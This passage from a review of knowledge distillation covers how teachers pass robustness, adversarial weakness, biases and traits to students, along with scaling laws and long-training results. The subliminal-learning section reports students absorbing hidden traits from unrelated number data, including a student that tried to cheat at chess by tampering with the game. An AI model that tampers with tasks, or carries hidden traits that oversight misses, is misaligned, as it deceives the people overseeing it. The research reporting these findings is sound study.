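In the control, shown in the last row, images built to fool an unrelated ResNet-18 fooled distilled students hardly more often than students trained alone, so distillation had not made the students easier to fool in general. They had acquired part of their own teacher's weakness without access to its weights. This weakness did not pass from a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to a convolutional network, which slides small filters across it.

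For the third test, Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Its prediction stayed the same after such a change for 92.5% of validation images. They then trained ResNet-18 models only on unaltered images. This agreement was 71.3% for a ResNet-18 trained alone, 82.1% for one distilled from this teacher, and 74.0% for one distilled from a teacher that had not trained on altered colours. About three quarters of the increase from 71.3% to 82.1% therefore depended on the teacher's colour training. Soft labels made by adding random noise to the true label barely increased the agreement, so softness alone cannot explain the increase.

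### Images unlike the student's training data

Distilled students also agreed with their teachers more often on kinds of images that neither had trained on. With VGG-19 as teacher and ResNet-18 as student, top-1 agreement on sketches rose from 33.6% for a student trained alone to 37.6% with soft labels. On silhouettes it rose from 12.8% to 31.3%, though the two runs differed considerably. On ordinary ImageNet images it rose only from 75.6% to 77.2%. Ojha and colleagues suggest that agreement has more room to rise on unfamiliar images, which would reconcile their results with the low fidelity that Stanton and colleagues found. But they did not include Stanton and colleagues' control, a student of a different teacher, so some of the increase may come from distilled students classifying unfamiliar images more accurately.

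A student can become much more accurate on kinds of images it never trained on if its teacher trained on them. Ojha and colleagues trained a small network on plain handwritten digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using only the plain digits. The distilled student's accuracy was 91.8% on coloured backgrounds, compared with 72.9% for a student trained alone, and 67.9% on photographic backgrounds, compared with 56.1%. It was slightly less accurate than the student trained alone on plain digits.

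A teacher's unequal performance across groups may pass to the student in the same way. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 teacher to classify faces by gender, using 4,000 images from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. Another ResNet-20, trained alone on a smaller, differently balanced set, was about equally accurate on all seven groups. The teacher was more accurate overall but did relatively badly on the seventh group. Distillation on the smaller set raised the student's overall accuracy, but accuracy on the seventh group rose less than on the others. This is weaker evidence of inheritance than the colour test, because Ojha and colleagues did not try a teacher trained on all seven groups, which would have shown whether the unequal gains came from the missing images.

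### Why outputs reveal so much

Ojha and colleagues explain these results in terms of the teacher's decision boundary, the surface where two classes are equally probable. Soft labels indicate how far each image lies from this boundary. In Phuong and Lampert's analysis of linear classifiers, enough soft labels determine the whole boundary. A student that recovers the boundary will classify every input as the teacher does, including kinds of input absent from its training data.

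To test this in neural networks, they drew planes through triplets of digit images and measured how far the teacher's and student's predictions overlapped on each plane. On coloured digits, the overlap with the teacher was 0.42 for students trained alone and 0.67 for those trained on soft labels. On plain digits, it was 0.91 and 0.93. This supports the idea that boundaries become more alike, but overlap is a measure of agreement, so it does not explain why the networks agree. Overlap also does not track accuracy closely. Contrastive students had an overlap of only 0.47 on coloured digits, yet their accuracy was 84.0%, eleven points above students trained alone.

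Random labels provide a cleaner test, because a student cannot guess them from any pattern in the data. In one experiment in *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, a teacher memorised random labels from three classes for points on a plane. Students trained on its soft labels for 60% of the points classified about half of the remaining points correctly, compared with about 30% for students trained on hard labels. The extra accuracy must have come from the shape of the teacher's function.

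Copying that function can also stop a student from generalising. The same paper describes small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, a task on which networks often memorise their training examples long before they learn the rule. When teachers had not yet fully learned the rule, students trained at temperature 10 matched their poor accuracy on new sums, even after five times as much training. At temperature 0.1, where the labels were almost hard, students with enough examples learned the rule and surpassed their teachers.

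### Inherited properties and accuracy

None of this establishes that inherited properties cause the usual gain in accuracy. In Ojha and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 students trained on soft labels, accuracy and inheritance often varied independently. A ResNet-18 trained alone reached 70.0% on ImageNet:

| Teacher | Property measured | Trained alone | Distilled | Distilled student's accuracy |
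|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Same answer after colour change | 71.3% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on altered colours | Same answer after colour change | 71.3% | 82.1% | 71.0% |
| Vision transformer | Fooled by teacher's adversarial images | 21.9% | 21.6% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained to rely on shape | Shape bias | 0.21 | 0.50 | 61.5% |

Both ResNet-50 teachers in the colour test raised accuracy by about one point, though only one of them passed on much stability under colour changes. The transformer raised accuracy a little without passing on its weakness. (Distilled students also trained for 100 epochs instead of 90, which may account for part of these small gains.)

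Shape bias is the share of correct answers that match the shape when an image combines, for example, a cat's shape with an elephant's texture. The teacher in the last row had trained on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks, which gave it a shape bias of 0.81 but an accuracy of only 60.2%. With a strong distillation term, the student acquired much of the bias and lost more than eight points of accuracy. Ojha and colleagues also tested distilled students that were no more accurate than one trained alone, and adversarial images made to fool the teacher still fooled the distilled students more often.

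Consistency across random crops is the inherited property most likely to improve ordinary test accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained without random crops reached 64.8% alone and 68.8% with a teacher that had trained on them. When the student also trained on random crops, the same teacher added only 0.9 points. The student that learned about crops only through the teacher also gave the same answer to two random crops of an image more often than a student trained alone. The teacher passed on the benefit of training that the student had not received, as in Hinton and colleagues' test on digits. In self-distillation, a teacher trained on the same images with the same augmentation has no such advantage to pass on.

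### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. It was trained on the numbers themselves, which are hard labels, and not on the teacher's probabilities.

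Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The student of the biased teacher named cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

Skills and harmful behaviour can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then fine-tuned a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When they updated only the attention layers in both models, the student reached 59.8%. They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only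 by tampering with the game. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

### The gradient-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student with the same starting weights. It assumes that the teacher takes one small gradient step, $\Delta_T$, to reduce its own loss. The student then takes one step to match the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. Li and colleagues work through the case of squared error. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs have moved by about $J\Delta_T$, so the student's step, with learning rate $\eta$, is

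$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_T^\top \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's. Since the teacher's step went downhill on the teacher's loss, the student's step cannot, to a first approximation, increase that loss.

Suppose a network has two weights and the teacher changes them by (0.3, 0.4). The student is trained to match the teacher's output, which equals the first weight minus the second and has therefore changed by −0.1. The student's step is proportional to (−0.1, 0.1), so its second weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's but its first moves in the opposite direction. The dot product of the two changes is still positive, since $-0.03 + 0.04 = 0.01$.

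If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and its $J$ is different. The product can then have either sign. Even when both start from the same weights, the theorem guarantees only the direction of one small step, not that the student will learn the trait.

An experiment on handwritten digits shows that the effect can persist through many steps. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs that represent nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits, with no training target for the auxiliary outputs, but these still change because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs. The student then learns to match only the auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise.

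Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this test with three auxiliary outputs and 100 random seeds. Students with the teacher's starting weights recognised 55.3% of digits on average, where guessing gives about 10%. The gradients for matching the teacher and for classifying digits were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive in 78% of steps. This slight alignment caused the learning, because when they removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit classification, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. In Li and colleagues' version, students reached 75.2% with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones.

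### Transfer between different language models

Researchers disagree about whether language models also need a shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this failure in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to prefer cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in one direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher generates shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Different models represent concepts by different directions, so one model's numbers need not produce the matching shift in another.

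Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the teacher's numbers reflect accidental connections in the weights, not meaningful associations such as the one between cats and nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the signal were based on learned associations, the noise should have weakened it.

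In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) nevertheless found transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. With number sequences from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% succeeded, and their median increase was 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared start, but the effect is usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between models.

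When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, they acquired the preference even from a different model, and sharing the teacher's starting weights gave no consistent advantage. One reason is that the teacher gives animal names small probabilities even when the text mentions no animals, which is an example of what Hinton called dark knowledge. Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss in a version that used only the teacher's most probable words. Transfer within one model fell sharply but did not disappear, while transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise found that Pythia students with a different base model acquired a trait as strongly as students with the teacher's starting weights. It attributes this to a structure in the output layer that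 models develop when they train on similar data.

The effect also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on (a LoRA adapter), although Tang and colleagues observed it in a much smaller model with all weights updated. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the opening instructions. One student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when given the instructions used in its fine-tuning, and in 12.9% without them.

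### Why shared starting weights did not raise fidelity on CIFAR-100

The digit experiment depends on shared starting weights, yet Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 students agreed with their teachers no more often when they started from the teacher's initial weights. One difference is that the ResNet-20 students train on the teacher's class probabilities for real photographs from CIFAR-100, which is enough to reach about 77% agreement from any starting weights. A weak effect of shared weights would be hard to detect on top of that. The digit student has no other source of information about digits, so the same kind of effect raises its accuracy visibly above chance.

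The teacher's distance from the common starting point also matters, because the theorem applies only while that distance is small. The digit teacher was a small network trained for five epochs, whereas a ResNet trained to classify CIFAR-100 ends far from its random initial weights. In the language-model experiments, the "shared start" is a fully trained model rather than random weights. The teacher is that model after an instruction or some fine-tuning, so the student begins close to the teacher's final state. The nearest equivalent in Stanton and colleagues' work is the student that started partway towards the teacher's final weights, and that student matched its teacher almost fully. Training CIFAR-100 teachers for different lengths of time from a shared start would test this explanation directly.

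Subliminal learning probably does not explain why a self-distilled student can outperform its teacher. It moves the student towards what the teacher has already learned, and it is usually strongest when the two start from the same weights. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, by contrast, self-distillation helps because the teacher and student start from different weights and so learn different features.

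## Does distillation lead to a better model or only to faster training?

Most experiments on distillation compare students at the end of one training run. The student that is ahead may be a better model, or may only have progressed faster towards a result that the other would also reach. The missing-features, statistical and regularisation accounts predict that distillation produces a better model, whereas the optimisation account predicts that it produces the same model sooner.

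### Why one comparison cannot settle the question

Suppose an ordinary student's loss after $t$ billion tokens of text is $2 + 1/\sqrt{t}$. One distilled student learns twice as fast, so its loss is $2 + 1/\sqrt{2t}$. Another learns at the ordinary speed, but its loss, $1.94 + 1/\sqrt{t}$, approaches a lower limit.

| Billions of tokens | Ordinary | Twice as fast | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
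| 25 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| 400 | 2.05 | 2.04 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.95 |

The two distilled students have the same loss at 25 billion tokens and differ only after longer training. The ordinary student can always match the fast learner by training on twice as much text, but it can never reach a loss of 1.95.

Longer training can mean more passes over the same examples or training on new ones. On the statistical account, new examples average out label noise but further passes do not, so the advantage of distillation should fade only as new examples accumulate. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems likewise guarantee a gain only while single-view examples are scarce, and regularisation matters less when data is plentiful. All four accounts are therefore consistent with distillation bringing no lasting benefit when data is unlimited, but they make different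 predictions about continued training on a fixed dataset.

### A scaling law for distilled language models

Busbridge and colleagues studied what happens as data grows. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, with teacher and student using different parts of the collection. Students learned only from the teacher's probabilities ($w = 1$), at temperature 1. A formula fitted to 697 results predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

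$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\widetilde{L}_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses on real text. The student has $N$ parameters and trains on $D$ tokens, and $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text, bringing the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through $L_T$.

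Improving the teacher lowers the first term but raises the factors that multiply the last bracket. As the teacher gets better, the student's loss can therefore fall at first and then rise, which is called the capacity gap. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, had already found that more accurate image networks often make worse teachers, and that stopping the teacher's training early helps.

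Busbridge and colleagues prove that a capacity gap can arise in a kernel model. Suppose the target function has three components, each with a coefficient of 1, and the student can represent only the first. A regulariser limits the length of the teacher's coefficient vector to 1.2. A teacher with one component learns the coefficient 1, and the student copies it. A teacher with more components has to fit them all within the limit, so each coefficient falls to 0.85 with two components and 0.69 with three. The teacher's error drops from 1.41 to 1.02 and then 0.53 as components are added, but the student's coefficient moves further from the correct value of 1. Without the limit, the extra components would not harm the student.

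The capacity gap depends on more than the teacher's size. In a synthetic task for small networks, students also got worse when a teacher of fixed size had trained on more than a certain amount of data.

### Where ordinary training catches up

With a modest amount of text and a suitable teacher, the distilled language models had a lower loss than the same models trained alone. With enough text, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation. Busbridge and colleagues explain that both models can represent the same functions. With more text, ordinary training approaches the best of these functions, while distillation approaches the best imitation of the teacher, which is equally good only if the teacher is ideal for that student.

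Students larger than their teachers showed the same limit. They had lower loss than their teachers at intermediate amounts of text, but with more text their loss rose back towards their teachers' loss.

These students never trained on the real next tokens. A teacher weight of zero is ordinary training, so if the weight can be chosen freely, a distilled student should never do worse than one trained alone. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher weight of $w = 1$ performed about as well as the best weight in their tests. But they suggest that true labels may matter more in very long runs, and that it may be best to start with distillation and switch to ordinary training later.

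The claim that the two methods reach the same limit also relies on extrapolating the formula. At a loss of 2.5, a 1% error is 0.025, which changes perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 2.5%, so the formula could miss a small lasting benefit from distillation. The formula also gives every student a higher loss than its teacher, because all its constants are positive, but some students in the experiments beat their teachers.

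### Counting the teacher's cost

Whether distillation saves computation depends on who pays for the teacher. Training a model on a token costs about as much as running it on three tokens. A teacher three times the student's size therefore roughly doubles the cost per token if it has to produce its probabilities during the student's training. Busbridge and colleagues compared four ways of counting:

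| Teacher costs counted | Typical situation | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| None | Teacher and stored outputs already exist | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Producing outputs | Teacher already exists | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Training | Many students will reuse stored outputs | Ordinary training |
| Both | One teacher trained for one student | Ordinary training |

The threshold rises with the student's size, because larger models need more text to approach their limit. In the last two rows, distillation catches up only at very large budgets. These rows count all of the teacher's training against one student, so distillation can still be worthwhile if a developer trains several students from the same teacher or also uses the teacher itself.

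Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters of the computation of ordinary training, and that distilling one with 10 billion parameters to a loss of 2.2 takes about half. They say these figures include all the computation the teacher requires, but they also find that ordinary training is always more efficient when all of it is counted, so the figures presumably exclude the teacher's training. Close to the lowest loss a student can reach, distillation needs more computation than ordinary training even if none of the teacher's computation is counted.

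### Gains after 50 billion tokens

Lu and Liu tried 24 teachers, with four sizes and six amounts of training text, for their student of 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. The ordinary student used the same text in the same order, so only the targets differed. The table gives the percentage improvement over ordinary training in perplexity on the same kind of text, perplexity on 11 other collections, and accuracy on 15 benchmarks:

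| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | Same kind of text | Other text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 50 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion, 100 billion | +4.2% | +8.9% | +3.2% |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

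The second row shows self-distillation with equal amounts of data. The student improved on all three measures, and so did self-distilled students of the other three sizes. But the teacher's and student's training text was sampled from the same pool with different random seeds, so the teacher's data probably included much text that the student's did not.

Training the teacher also took as much compute as another 50 billion tokens of ordinary training. A model of this size trained without a teacher had a perplexity of 12.2 after 50 billion tokens and 11.2 after 100 billion, an improvement of about 8%, compared with 1% from self-distillation. For a developer who has no teacher, more ordinary training would have been the better use of compute, in line with the scaling law.

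With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's gain on benchmarks peaked at 30 billion tokens of teacher training and then declined, which is a capacity gap. Lu and Liu also found that, at high teacher weights, the teacher's loss predicted the gain on the same kind of text regardless of the teacher's size, as in the formula of Busbridge and colleagues. It did not predict the gain on other text, where smaller teachers that had trained on more text could produce better students than larger teachers with a lower loss.

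Whether distillation produces a better model can therefore depend on the test. All three smaller teachers trained on 50 billion tokens made an 8-billion-parameter student 0.6% to 3.2% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.4% to 4.8% better at predicting other text. Less noisy targets alone would not obviously produce this pattern. Regularisation might, if it stopped the student from fitting peculiarities of its training data, but the experiments do not test that explanation.

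### Very long training on images

An influential result from image classification seems to contradict the scaling law. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for up to 9,600 epochs, far longer than usual. Its teacher was a much larger ResNet with 83.0% accuracy. In one version, they computed the teacher's soft labels once and reused them. In two others, the teacher labelled every altered image the student saw, either a new random crop or a mixture of two images.

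| Targets | 90 epochs | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 76.59% | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% | – |
| Reused soft labels | 76.45% | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
| New labels for each crop | 78.05% | 80.08% | 81.15% | 81.58% | 81.76% |
| New labels for each mixture | 78.00% | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |

Faster learning cannot explain the difference of about four points between the first and last rows. The student with true labels had stopped improving by 1,200 epochs and later overfitted, so more training would not have let it catch up. Soft labels alone cannot explain the difference either, because the student with reused soft labels had almost the same peak and the same decline. The lasting gain came from having the teacher label an endless supply of altered images. A mixture of two photographs has no obvious true label, but the teacher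 still gives an output for the student to match.

The teacher had also trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. A student distilled for a million epochs on only 1,020 flower photographs reached 96.9% accuracy, while the best network trained from scratch on the labels reached 66.4%. But a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained on the flowers reached 97.5%, so the additional photographs could account for the student's whole gain on flowers. On pets, food and scenes, the distilled student beat a ResNet-50 pretrained in the same way by two to three percentage points.

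Beyer and colleagues also found a case where training was faster but the final result was no better. On ImageNet, a student that began distillation from pretrained weights was 2.6 points ahead of one that began from random weights after 30 epochs. They were level after 1,200 epochs, and the pretrained one was slightly behind after 4,800, so a short experiment would have wrongly suggested a lasting advantage.

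Later work shows that long distillation does not always beat ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues found that more training improved their distilled language models too, but that ordinary training improved them more unless the teacher was ideal. They are unsure why their result differs from Beyer and colleagues', and list differences in data repetition, task and architecture. The quality of the teacher also matters. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation lowered accuracy on the same food photographs, but their teacher was only 70.8% accurate, while a student trained on the labels reached 81.8%. Beyer and colleagues' teacher was 86.2% accurate, and their student reached 87.2%.

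### Which account fits which kind of training

The results conflict less once experiments are grouped by how much new data the student sees.

| Kind of training | What happens to the lead of distillation | Accounts that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Many passes over a small image set | Extra passes probably do not remove it | Missing features, regularisation |
| One pass over abundant text | It shrinks as the student reads more | Statistical, optimisation |
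| Student with less data than its teacher | It shrinks as the student gets new data | Statistical, missing features |

A network trained alone on a small image set has little left to learn from its labels after many passes, so the optimisation account does not easily explain why it would still perform worse than a distilled one. The statistical account explains such a gap well only when many labels are wrong. The evidence from very long training is incomplete for self-distillation, because Beyer and colleagues' teacher was larger than the student and was trained on more data.

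Text is different because the next token is often uncertain, so each real token is a noisy sample of what could have come next. The language-model teachers in Busbridge and colleagues' study were also well calibrated, as the statistical account requires. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on average. The best temperature was 1, whereas image experiments often favour higher ones. Busbridge and colleagues suspect that repeated data explains the difference. An image teacher has usually memorised the labels of the images it teaches from, while their teachers labelled text from a part of the collection they had not trained on.

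When a model sees each training example only once, training for fewer steps also means using less data. The statistical and optimisation accounts therefore predict nearly the same result, that distillation gives the student an early lead that fades. The speed-up that Xie and colleagues measured on high-entropy text supports both accounts.

When a student has less data than its teacher, distillation gives it information that its own examples do not contain. Longer training on those examples alone would not supply this information, so distillation produces a better final model for that dataset, until the student has enough labelled examples of its own.

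Whether distillation leads to a better model may depend more on the number of passes over the data than on whether the data are images or text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) considers language models trained on limited text with unlimited computation, and proposes judging methods by the limits that their scaling curves approach. It reports that self-distillation, done correctly, can improve on ordinary pretraining even with optimal regularisation. This result is closer to those on small image sets than to those on abundant text.

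### An experiment that would separate the two

A direct test would vary the number of passes and the number of new examples independently. The synthetic version of CIFAR-10 that Lanzillotta and colleagues used has about six million images, which is enough for this test. Researchers would train pairs of students with the same architecture and starting weights, one on true labels and the other on a teacher's outputs. Each teacher would have the same architecture as its students and train on the same images, so it could not pass on information from additional data.

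One series of runs would use 50,000 images and increase the number of epochs from 100 to several thousand. The other would use each image once and increase the number of images to six million. Researchers would tune regularisation separately for each student at every training length and compare the students at their best validation accuracy, so that overfitting in the longest runs would not determine the result.

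If distillation only speeds up training, the student trained alone will eventually match the distilled student's accuracy in both series. If distillation produces a better model from limited data, the student trained alone will level off at a lower accuracy in the first series but close the gap in the second.

Researchers could then take the distilled student from the first series and continue training it on the true labels alone. If the missing-features account is right, the student should keep its lead, because it has already learned the extra features and training on the labels should do little to remove them. If the regularisation account is right, the lead should shrink as the student fits the original labels more closely. Nagarajan and colleagues tried a similar switch midway through training, and it hurt the student whose teacher had fitted all its labels. Switching after the student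 has stopped improving would show whether its advantage depends on continued training with the teacher.
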